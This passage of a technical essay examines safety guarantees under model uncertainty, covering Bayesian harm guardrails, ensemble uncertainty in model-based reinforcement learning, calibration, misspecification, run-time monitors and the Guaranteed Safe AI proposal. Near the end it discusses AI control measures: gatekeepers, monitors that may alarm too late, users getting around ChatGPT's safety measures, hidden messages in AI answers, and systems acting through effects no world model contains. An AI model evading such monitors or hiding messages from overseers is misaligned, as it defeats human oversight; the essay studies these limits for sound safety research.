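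|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.002 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm is 0.052, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action if it used the average. This guardrail uses the bound, which is 0.2, so it rejects the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory, so its bound is never below the true probability of harm. The observations do not have to be independent, but the list of theories must be countable and the true theory must have a positive prior probability. Since nobody knows which theory is true, the designer has to assume a minimum for its prior probability to choose α. If that minimum and δ are both 0.01, α must be below 0.0001. The guardrail then keeps the fourth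 theory too, and the bound rises to 0.9.

They also prove a result that does not need α, for independent observations from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm probability from the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, this value is at least the true probability of harm. The proof does not give the number of observations needed, and it assumes that no two theories make the same predictions.

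Bengio and colleagues tested both guardrails in a game with ten actions, where a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were few but reward was low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

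The prior gave each of the 1,024 possible lists the same probability, so the main assumption was true by design. With this prior, the theorem provides a guarantee only if α is below about 0.001, where the guardrail was extremely cautious. Bengio and colleagues name excessive caution as an open problem. Others include how to estimate the probabilities of the theories efficiently and how to stop an agent from finding actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

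Neither safety proposal gives a guarantee if the true model has a prior probability of 0, because Bayes' rule can never raise that probability above 0.

### Whether a prior invents knowledge

A prior may express more knowledge than the engineer has. Badings and colleagues made this objection to treating a car's unknown mass as random, and it applies to the drone as well. Suppose the operator has seen 499 safe crossings and one crash, and started with a uniform prior, which treats every crossing probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The predicted probability of completing the windy route is then

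(500 · 501) / (600 · 601) ≈ 0.695

This is below 0.80, so the drone should take the sheltered route. Another operator might use a prior equivalent to a uniform prior plus 500 earlier safe crossings. The same data then give 0.827, so the drone should take the windy route, but that decision relies on nonexistent evidence if nobody flew those 500 crossings.

On the other hand, a pure worst-case analysis leaves out knowledge that the engineer has. Schnitzer and colleagues take a risk-based approach because they consider the worst case over all parameter values potentially too conservative. The minimax theorem implies that the worst-case value for the robot with two doors is the same as if the engineer were certain that a power failure had locked both doors, even if maintenance records show that this rarely happens.

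The engineer can avoid both extremes by using a set of priors. If the records justify only an upper bound of 0.02 on the probability of a power failure, the robot that tries both doors still gets out with probability at least 0.98 under every prior that satisfies the bound. The engineer then has to defend the bound, but not an exact probability for each candidate.

The choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. An operator who has seen 10,000 crashes in five million crossings gets 0.819 with either of the two priors above. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be too little data to correct a bad prior.

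## Ensembles of learned models in planning

In the methods described so far, an engineer writes down the candidate models or draws them from a known range of conditions. This is rarely possible for a walking robot whose state consists of dozens of joint angles and speeds, so engineers often train a neural network on recorded data to predict the robot's next state. A single network gives little indication of where its predictions are poor, so they train several networks on the same task, called an ensemble, and use the disagreement between their predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

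### Training the members

Each network takes a state and an action and returns the mean μ and variance σ² of a normal distribution over the next state. Suppose for simplicity that the state is a single number. If the recorded next state was y, training tries to minimise the loss

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

The second term penalises errors, especially when the predicted variance is small. The first term prevents the network from reducing this penalty by predicting a huge variance everywhere. For a fixed μ, the average loss over many similar records is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error on those records, so with enough data the network learns how noisy the system is.

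The members of an ensemble must be trained differently, or they would all be identical. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) train five networks by bootstrapping: for each network, they draw N records at random from the N available, allowing repeats. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) found that bootstrapping made their results worse, because each network is then trained on only about 63% of the distinct records. They instead gave every network all the data and varied only the starting weights and the order of the records.

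Where there are many records, all networks that fit them well make nearly the same predictions. Elsewhere, the loss hardly constrains the predictions, which then depend on the starting weights and the training sample. If all the flights in a log were in winds below 5 m/s, one network may predict that a drone's drift keeps growing as the wind rises to 12 m/s and another that it levels off, even though both fit the log equally well. A single network's variance output cannot replace a comparison between networks. Chua and colleagues warn that this output can take arbitrary values far from the data.

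### Splitting the variance

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combine the M members into a mixture that gives each the same weight. If member m predicts mean μₘ and variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term is the average of the members' variances and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their means and represents epistemic uncertainty.

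Suppose five networks predict how many metres a drone will move in one step. Their means are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, and each predicts a variance of 0.04. The average of the means is 1.0, and the squared deviations from it are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.02. The total variance is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. Data from more flights should reduce the 0.02, but the 0.04 comes from gusts and would remain.

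The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is only meaningful if the training loss makes the networks learn the noise. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the code of RWM-U, a method for four-legged robots from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). The code draws a random prediction μ + σz, where z is standard normal noise, and uses its squared error from the observed value y as the loss. On average this equals (y − μ)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0 however noisy the robot is. Singh found that the predicted variances did collapse. This makes the aleatoric term useless, but RWM-U's policy depends only on the epistemic one.

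### Three ways to plan with an ensemble

Suppose that the drone can choose between the manoeuvre above, A, and a more familiar one, B, for which the five means are 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The reward is the distance it moves. A planner can average the predictions, subtract a penalty for disagreement, or forbid actions whose disagreement exceeds a limit:

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
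| Average of the members | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
| Average minus standard deviation of the means | 0.86 | 0.89 | B |
| Largest difference between two members at most 0.3 | 0.40, forbidden | 0.04, allowed | B |

At each step, PETS, an algorithm by Chua and colleagues, generates many possible action sequences, simulates each with 20 runs spread over its five networks, and averages the rewards. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. On a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than PPO, two algorithms that learn without a model of the environment. On most of the four test tasks, an ensemble whose members also predicted variances performed best, and a single network without a variance output performed worst.

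An average over ensemble members, like an average over candidate models, can hide a very bad result in one member. PETS can recover from some bad choices because it retrains its networks on the results of each trial. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns a policy from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out, so nothing corrects a wrong prediction before the policy is used. Two methods from 2020 address this problem.

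Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error. If u never underestimates that error at any state or action, the expected total reward in the penalised model is provably a lower bound on the expected total reward in the real environment. In the proof, the difference between a policy's value in the model and its real value is a sum of one-step differences along the simulated run. Each of these is at most λ times the error of the predicted distribution, so subtracting λu from the reward at every step is enough to offset them.

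The penalty the theorem requires can be very large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, then λ = γ/(1 − γ) = 99. A model that puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong states has an L1 error of 0.01, so the penalty is 0.99 per step, almost as large as the maximum reward.

In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ by experiment and set u to the largest standard deviation any member predicts. They say this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also does not measure disagreement between the members' means. If every member also predicted a variance of 0.04 for manoeuvre B, both manoeuvres would get the same penalty and the planner would still choose A.

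MOPO scored higher than MBPO, a similar method without the penalty, on 11 of 12 standard datasets. It also learned to run and jump from records of a simulated robot running, with an average score of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a limit instead. They call a state and action known if the model's predicted distribution is guaranteed to be within α of the true one, meaning that the two never differ by more than α in the probability of any set of next states. Every other action leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a large negative reward. Apart from an error in the distribution of starting states, a policy's value in this model can exceed its real value by at most

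2γRα / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 19,800α. Values then lie between −100 and 100, so α = 0.0001 gives a useful margin of about 2, while α = 0.01 gives 198 and says almost nothing.

The MOReL program that Kidambi and colleagues tested has no such guarantee. It trains four networks and treats an action as known if the largest difference between any two of their predictions is below a tuned threshold. It had the best average result in 12 of 20 settings. In the tests, a policy's value in the pessimistic model never greatly exceeded its real value. On 12 datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO's published scores averaged 36.6, although MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah datasets.

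Yu and colleagues think their softer penalty may have an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. A fixed limit prevents this even if the risk is small and the gain is large.

Many recent methods still use these ideas. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) calls PETS-style ensembles a particularly successful design. RWM-U subtracts a penalty as MOPO does, but bases it on the standard deviation of the members' means. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the worst transitions near the predicted ones, as nature does in a robust MDP, and cuts off simulated runs where MOReL's disagreement measure is too high. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a run when the model becomes unreliable, but gives a reward of 0 instead of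 a large negative one. Ending the run therefore acts as a penalty only if the policy could have received more than 0 by continuing.

### One member per run or a new one at each step

A simulated run of many steps can use the same ensemble member throughout or draw a new one at each step. Chua and colleagues tested both. Using the same member throughout treats the members as possible versions of one fixed environment, as in static uncertainty. Drawing a new member at each step is the same mistake as averaging a gate that is either open or closed, unless the unknown quantity changes at every step.

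Suppose that the drone repeats manoeuvre A 100 times and that a no-fly zone begins 115 metres away:

| How the program simulates the run | Standard deviation of final position | Probability of entering the zone |
|---|---|---|
| One member for the whole run | 14.3 m | 0.20 |
| New member at each step | 2.4 m | almost 0 |

If a simulation uses the same ensemble member at every step, the member that predicts 1.2 metres per step moves the drone about 120 metres, so one model in five puts it in the zone. When the simulation switches to a new member at each step, high and low predictions largely cancel out and the simulated drone no longer enters the zone.

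*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) likewise points out that the two options define different objectives and that one cannot generally replace the other. Keeping one member throughout a run also makes it possible to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which is the variation among runs of the same member, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the variation among the members' averages, at the end of a run. The choice made little difference to the rewards in the PETS experiments, but PETS replans after every action, so it depends less on long simulations than a proof about 100 steps would.

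RWM-U uses a third option, in which all members start each step from the ensemble's average prediction. In the drone example, the standard deviation of their means would then be only 0.14 metres at step 100, the same as at step 1, even if the average prediction was 20 metres off by then.

### Whether disagreement tracks error

Suppose engineers train five networks on thousands of dry-road stops to predict a car's stopping distance from its speed and brake pressure. At 20 m/s, the networks predict 28.9, 29.0, 29.1, 29.2 and 29.3 metres. The car then brakes on ice, where the friction coefficient is 0.1 instead of 0.7, and takes about 204 metres to stop. Because the training data included no icy roads, the networks agree but are all wrong by about 175 metres. MOReL would treat this action as known, and a penalty for disagreement would be close to 0.

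The inputs do not include road friction, so the networks cannot distinguish this stop from thousands of others. If the inputs included road temperature, the input for this stop would at least be unusual. The networks might then disagree, but their training would not guarantee it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) therefore advises treating disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not as a general detector of abnormal situations.

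Planning makes errors shared by all ensemble members more dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy searches for actions with a high predicted reward and so tends to find the model's blind spots. Suppose all members wrongly predict an excellent result for one in 1,000 action sequences. A planner that tries 5,000 random sequences will find at least one of these with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, and will probably choose it.

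Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured how well disagreement between networks tracks their prediction error on a simulated cheetah. Five networks with different starting weights predicted features of future images. The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if larger disagreement always goes with larger error and 0 if there is no such tendency. The correlation was 0.678 near the behaviour in the training data. Under random behaviour it was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080), so disagreement gave no detectable information about which predictions were worse. In a further test, the correlation fell when either the starting situations or the actions were less familiar.

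An obvious remedy is to add a second warning signal based on the distance from the training data. Giving both signals equal weight slightly improved the ranking for the original five networks. Vakalis then applied the same formula, without adjusting it, to two other kinds of model:

| Model | Disagreement alone | Disagreement and distance | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
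| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

Disagreement was informative for both models, but adding the distance made the ranking slightly worse. All the tests used one simulated task, so the exact correlations may not carry over to other robots. The tests do show that a good correlation on familiar data is poor evidence that the correlation will hold on unfamiliar data.

Even when disagreement ranks errors correctly, it can badly underestimate their size. Singh tested a published RWM-U model on 200 seconds of data from a four-legged robot. After 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of the true values were within one standard deviation of the prediction, using the standard deviation across the ensemble's members. If the errors were normally distributed, a standard deviation of the right size would have included 68%, so the members' standard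 deviation was about 17 times too small.

When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, this share rose to 33%, corresponding to a factor of about 2.3. Part of the remaining error may arise because the five members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers, so they can't disagree about anything the shared part leaves out. The study covers one robot and one gait. Nobody recorded which data the published model was trained on, so the test data may have been among them, and the correlation of 0.90 is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations.

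In Singh's tests, the error in scale grew with the length of the run, so no single λ in a MOPO-style penalty corrects it at every step. If the error were constant, the engineer could correct it by choosing a larger λ.

### Why agreement proves nothing

Let y be the true value that the members are trying to predict. Their average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

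Disagreement measures only the second part. The first part is the error the members share, which nobody can calculate without knowing y. In the braking example, the first part is about 30,600 and the second is 0.02. Disagreement is therefore a lower bound on the average squared error, whereas a safety proof needs an upper bound. The theorems for MOPO and MOReL assume such an upper bound, but the implementations use an estimate instead, which may be too low.

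An engineer could treat the five networks as the candidates in an MEMDP and prove that a policy meets the requirement in all of them. The proof would cover only those five models, and there is usually no reason to think one of them is exactly right. A robust MDP that covers the range between their predictions has the same weakness, because the true environment may lie outside that range.

Training more networks does not solve this because, unlike independently sampled environments, networks trained on the same data are only samples of what the training procedure produces. If 1,000 of them pass a test, nearly all other networks trained the same way would pass too, but they might all be wrong about ice.

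### Calibrating on held-out data

To get an upper bound on the error, the engineer can compare the ensemble with real data kept out of its training. Conformal prediction does this without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. For a one-step prediction, it can work as follows:

1. For each of n held-out steps, divide the ensemble's error by the standard deviation of its members' means.
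2. Sort these ratios and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new step, predict the range μ̄ ± q times the members' standard deviation.

With 999 held-out steps and δ = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest ratio. If q is 6, the range for the drone's manoeuvre A is 1.0 ± 0.85 metres. The next position falls within such a range with probability at least 0.99 if the new step and the held-out steps are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition. The guarantee holds even if the ensemble is poor, but q is then large and the range is wide.

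A planner can easily break this condition. If the held-out steps come from a human pilot and the new policy flies faster or closer to obstacles, the new steps come from a different distribution. Collecting held-out data with the new policy would solve this, but it requires flying the drone before that policy is verified.

The probability of 0.99 is also an average over all situations. If 1% of a car's stops are on ice, the range could be wrong for every icy stop and still be right for all the rest. The uncertain transition set of a robust MDP needs a bound for each state and action, which the average does not provide.

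Long runs need more data. Over 100 steps with an error probability of 0.01 each, the probabilities add up to 1, so there is no guarantee that all the ranges are right. To keep the total at 0.01, each step's error probability can be at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 held-out steps. The engineer can instead calibrate on whole runs, using the largest ratio in each run as its score. A 99% guarantee then requires at least 99 runs, which again have to be exchangeable with those of the new policy. Singh had 20 separate stretches of data, which could support a guarantee of at most 20/21, or about 95%, even if they were independent.

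Singh tried a simpler correction and did not claim a conformal guarantee for it. For each length of simulation, Singh used nine episodes to determine a scaling factor for the standard deviation and tested it on the tenth. For the published model, this gave the right coverage within one standard deviation but not within two. Safety often depends on rare large errors, so this correction would not be enough for a proof. Tests on episodes that a model had definitely not seen gave mixed results.

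The engineer also has to calibrate the error that matters for the property being verified. Vakalis compared five published sizes of TD-MPC2. All five predicted rewards with small errors, but some were much worse at predicting how actions would change the robot's movement, and those models tended to perform worse. Calibrating the reward predictions would not have revealed this problem.

### Bounding the error between data points

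Another approach uses a limit on how sharply the real system can change. Suppose that the true next state changes by at most L times any change in the state and action, and the ensemble's average prediction by at most K times. If the prediction was off by e at a recorded point, then at a distance d from that point it is off by at most

e + (L + K) · d

For e = 0.05, L = 1, K = 2 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.35. The engineer can add this margin to the predictions and build an interval MDP over regions of the state space, much as with the Gaussian-process bounds of Jackson and colleagues. Unlike disagreement, the margin is a true upper bound if L is correct. If the system is noisy, the engineer also needs a bound on the noise or a description of its distribution.

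An engineer can calculate a valid K from a network's weights, though it may be much too high. L describes the real system, so it has to come from physics or some other source. Data can show that a proposed L is too low, but not that it is high enough everywhere. For MOPO, Yu and colleagues consider a similar assumption, a limit on how sharply a policy's true value can change from state to state, and say it is generally impossible to verify in their setting.

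The bound also requires data close to every state the policy may visit. Covering a ten-dimensional state space with ten values per dimension takes ten billion records, or more than six years of continuous recording at 50 records per second. The robot in Singh's study has 45 state dimensions. Policies that stay near recorded behaviour need far fewer records, but the proof must also show that they stay there.

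Neither approach helps with the icy road if the data and the state leave out friction. Held-out stops on dry roads match the model's prediction, even though that prediction is wrong on ice. The icy stop has the same speed and brake pressure as a recorded stop, so its distance d from the data is 0 and the bound allows almost no error, but the actual error is 175 metres.

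## When the true environment matches none of the models

Suppose an engineer has two candidate models of a robot's manoeuvre, which succeeds with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, but the true probability is 0.5. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that none of the candidate models matches the true environment.

Every guarantee based on a set of models or a prior assumes that the true environment matches one of the models considered. A robust guarantee applies only if the true transition function is in the uncertain transition set, and an average over a prior covers only candidates with a positive prior probability. Guarantees with a confidence level also need this assumption, because the confidence level allows only for unrepresentative samples. If the assumption is false, the guarantee may still hold, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

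### A belief split between two wrong models

Suppose that the engineer starts with equal probabilities for the two candidates and watches 100 trials. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 model by 9, and each failure divides them by 9:

| Successes in 100 trials | Odds of 0.9 against 0.1 | Belief in 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 to 81 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 51 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 |
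| 55 | 3.5 billion to 1 | almost 1 |

With 50 successes and 50 failures, the belief equals the prior, because both candidates give the observed sequence the same probability, 0.9⁵⁰ · 0.1⁵⁰ = 0.09⁵⁰. A model with success probability 0.5 gives it 0.25⁵⁰, which is about 1.5 · 10²² times as much. Bayes' rule can't show that both candidates fit badly, because it only compares them with each other.

The engineer would be lucky to see an even split, since exactly 50 successes occur only about 8% of the time when the true probability is 0.5. In the other 92% of cases, the engineer ends up at least 98.7% sure of one of the two wrong models. More data would not help. If the true probability were 0.6, the engineer's belief would settle on the 0.9 model, and after 600 successes in 1,000 trials the odds in its favor would be 9²⁰⁰ to 1.

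### Testing each model against the data

The engineer can find the problem by testing each candidate on its own. If the true probability were 0.9, the chance of 50 or fewer successes in 100 trials would be below 10⁻²³. If it were 0.1, the chance of 50 or more successes would be just as small, so the engineer should reject both candidates.

The running test behind confidence sequences finds the error much sooner. Suppose that after k successes in n trials, the program assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to success on the next trial. After eight successes in 16 trials, its predictions make the observed outcomes about 1,060 times as probable as either candidate does. With δ = 0.001, the limit for this ratio is 1,000, so the program rejects both candidates and the list is empty.

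Such a test detects only errors that affect what it measures. Suppose the robot succeeds in the first 50 trials and fails in the last 50. The total fits a probability of 0.5, but the environment has probably changed halfway through, and the engineer has to compare the two halves to notice. The test also needs data from the relevant conditions. The five networks that agreed about the stopping distance were all wrong on ice, and no number of stops on dry roads could have revealed this error.

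### Enlarging the set

An engineer who has rejected both candidates can replace them with the interval [0.1, 0.9], which contains 0.5, but this can weaken the guarantee considerably. For the earlier requirement that two attempts have the same outcome, the guarantee drops from 0.82 to 0.5, or to 0.18 if the probability can be 0.9 on the first attempt and 0.1 on the second.

To limit this loss, Seshia and colleagues recommend using probabilities wherever they can be estimated reliably, and sets of possible behaviours only for the rest.

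A larger set can sometimes cover a variable that the engineer never thought of. An interval of [0.996, 1] for each segment covers both calm and windy days, even if the model has no variable for wind, because wind only changes the probabilities of transitions that the model already has. Widening the intervals can't cover an outcome that has no state in the model. The engineer also needs a reason to choose a particular width. For the car, a set that covers ice has to allow stopping distances seven times as long as on a dry road, so a car at 20 m/s must keep more than 200 metres from any obstacle instead of about 30. An engineer who has not thought of ice has no reason to choose a factor of seven over a factor of two.

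### Checking the assumptions during operation

The engineer can have a monitor check the proof's assumptions while the system runs and switch to a fallback if one fails, instead of covering every possibility in advance. Introspective environment modelling aims to find assumptions that the system can monitor. Seshia (2019) states the problem formally in *Introspective Environment Modeling* and describes an approach to a simplified version, for planning with temporal-logic requirements.

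ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, starts from a model that has a safety proof. It derives a formula that compares consecutive measurements and holds only if some run of the model could lead from one to the next. As long as the formula holds, the proof applies to what the system has done so far. The method also checks control decisions before the system carries them out. To cover the time until the next measurement, it needs a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model.

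A monitor is only useful if its warning comes while the fallback can still work. Suppose that a car travelling at 20 m/s starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle. Its safety proof assumes a dry road, but the road is icy. On a dry road the car would slow by 6.9 m/s every second. The monitor measures only 1 m/s, so it raises the alarm after 0.2 seconds. By then, the car has 36 metres left and needs about 200 to stop. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at 8.4 m/s or less. A sensor that detects ice on the road ahead could trigger the alarm early enough for the car to slow down, but the engineer would have to anticipate ice to include one.

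Detecting a change in a probability can be even slower. Suppose the drone's probability of crossing a segment drops from 0.998 to 0.995. Even a monitor that tests for exactly this change after every crossing, with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, needs roughly 3,000 crossings on average to detect it. The operator would lose about 15 drones in the meantime. If wind is the cause, measuring it before take-off is much better.

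The fallback must be safe as well. In the Simplex technique, a complex controller that may make mistakes runs alongside a simple, verified backup. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) describes a version called black-box simplex. The program checks only that the system stays in states from which the backup can recover, so it does not have to prove that the complex controller is always safe. If two more steps under the complex controller would take the system out of these states, the backup takes over at the next step.

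The engineer still needs a model to calculate which states are recoverable. In the braking example, a calculation for dry roads would class the car as recoverable at 40 metres, because full braking on a dry road would stop it in about 30. The proof for the backup therefore has to hold even when the assumptions that the monitor checks are false.

Researchers have built tools for parts of this work. A tutorial by Torfah, Junges and colleagues presents VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for modelling and testing systems with learned components, and stresses the role of run-time monitors. *Analysis and Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems via Environmental Domain Knowledge & Modeling* treats the environment as a second system with its own documented assumptions. Engineers verify against these assumptions at design time and monitor them later. But Seshia and colleagues wrote that extracting assumptions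 about the environment, turning them into monitors and deciding what the system should do when an assumption fails was a largely unsolved problem.

### Operating only where the model is valid

The operator can also keep the system out of conditions that nobody can model well. A drone might fly only in winds below 5 m/s, or a delivery robot might stay inside one warehouse. Makers of automated vehicles call the permitted conditions the operational design domain.

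This makes the proof easier but requires someone to recognise when the permitted conditions end. Suppose again that half of all days are windy, and that the windy route succeeds with probability 1 on calm days and 0.670 on windy ones. An operator who uses this route only on calm days has a guarantee of 1. If the weather check mistakes one windy day in ten for a calm one, the probability of arrival on days that pass the check is

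(0.5 · 1 + 0.05 · 0.670) / 0.55 ≈ 0.97

The verification program would still report 1, because its model contains only calm days.

Conditions may also change during a flight. If the wind can rise within ten minutes and the route takes half an hour, a measurement at take-off is not enough. The operator also needs a reliable forecast or places to land along the route. Even then, a limit on wind speed does not protect against a danger that nobody listed, such as ice on the rotors.

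### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose applying model-based verification to advanced AI systems. They argue that testing can't give strong enough assurance because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI's ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

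The proposal combines a world model that predicts how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of violating the specification. These correspond to E, φ and the model checker in ordinary verification, but on a far larger scale. By definition, the world model should cover every future effect of the AI system and its environment that matters to the specification, so "guaranteed safe" already implies that the model is not misspecified.

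Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if someone succeeded in building them:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from scientists |
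| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

One system can mix levels, for instance with a stricter model of its own machinery than of the people around it.

The proposal's world model can represent uncertainty in both of the ways described so far, as a probability distribution over models or as a set of allowed behaviours with no probabilities assigned. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the second for modelling people, since a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible.

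They also give a formula that bounds the effect of errors in the model itself. If a policy provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires ε to be at most about 0.00001. The verifier can't calculate ε, because ε depends on how the model compares with the world.

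For models learned from data, Dalrymple and colleagues note that machine learning is prone to confident errors in new situations. They write that Bayesian inference over models solves this in theory, and that more computation could bring approximations closer to the exact result. But in the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the program computed the exact belief and still usually gave a wrong model a probability close to 1, because the right model wasn't on the list. More computation can correct errors in calculating the belief, but it doesn't add missing models to the list.

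They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They first argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a planner needs to predict only the results of the plans it chooses, and it can avoid plans whose results are hard to predict. A verifier has to rule out harm from every action it permits, using a model that people can check. They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

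### Whether the world model can be good enough

Ammann, who does not speak for everyone behind the proposal, responds to several critics. Andrew Dickson, one of the most detailed, argues that proofs about AI systems will at best cover simplified approximations of the physical world over short periods. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that its software had no internal errors but proved nothing about the landing, or even about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the initial state of the relevant parts of the world. He expects AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, which he considers the main difficulty.

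The dispute is partly about what the proposal promises. Dickson says its advocates mostly seek proofs of a 0% failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme described below, replied that the aim is a bound on the probability of failure. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues supports him, since it allows probabilistic bounds. But proving either a 0% or a 1% bound requires a correct model.

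Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model must be sound and need not be exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature, and it doesn't need complete data about the initial state. This is the reasoning behind interval MDPs. It is correct, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over whether such a model can include everything that might really happen and still be narrow enough to prove something useful.

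DNA synthesis is a good test case. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that it is enough to check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, because the virus can't infect anyone if no pair could let it into a cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of a larger set. It covers only infection of human cells, so a sequence that lets a bacterium produce a toxin, or a virus that destroys crops, could pass. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, suggests in the discussion below Ammann's response that a safety board approve a list of permitted sequences and that the synthesis machine be proven to make only those. The proof then needs no model of the human body, but the board still has to judge which sequences are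 safe.

Dickson's remaining objection is that a user cannot tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could connect a proof to a particular device but would not show that the world model is right.

Ammann also limits the approach to fields with well-established science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and says it does not suit chatbots. The approach is meant for AI systems that are too dangerous for people to use directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles. A system that could exploit such principles might act through effects that no world model contains.

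One comment on the response, apparently by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic whom Ammann answers, criticizes this combination of claims. The commenter says that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of current and near-future AI to argue that it is important. He doubts that anyone can build useful sound models of this kind, and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter asks how anyone would build one for human psychology. For the related problem of hidden messages in an AI system's answers, Ammann suggests accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, so it can convey at most one bit. This avoids modelling the reader's mind, but few tasks involving people have a single provably correct answer.

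The comment also calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee. But when a guarantee depends on assumptions, a monitor is useful for checking whether they still hold. The word "guaranteed" is then justified only if the monitor can detect every relevant failure in time.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

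The demonstration that critics ask for was a central aim of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author. The original plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical fields behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified outputs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine British teams would develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

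ARIA has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled the £18 million part of the programme meant to develop specialised machine-learning systems. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he expected general AI models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to an open-source toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and chose cybersecurity as the main field instead, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

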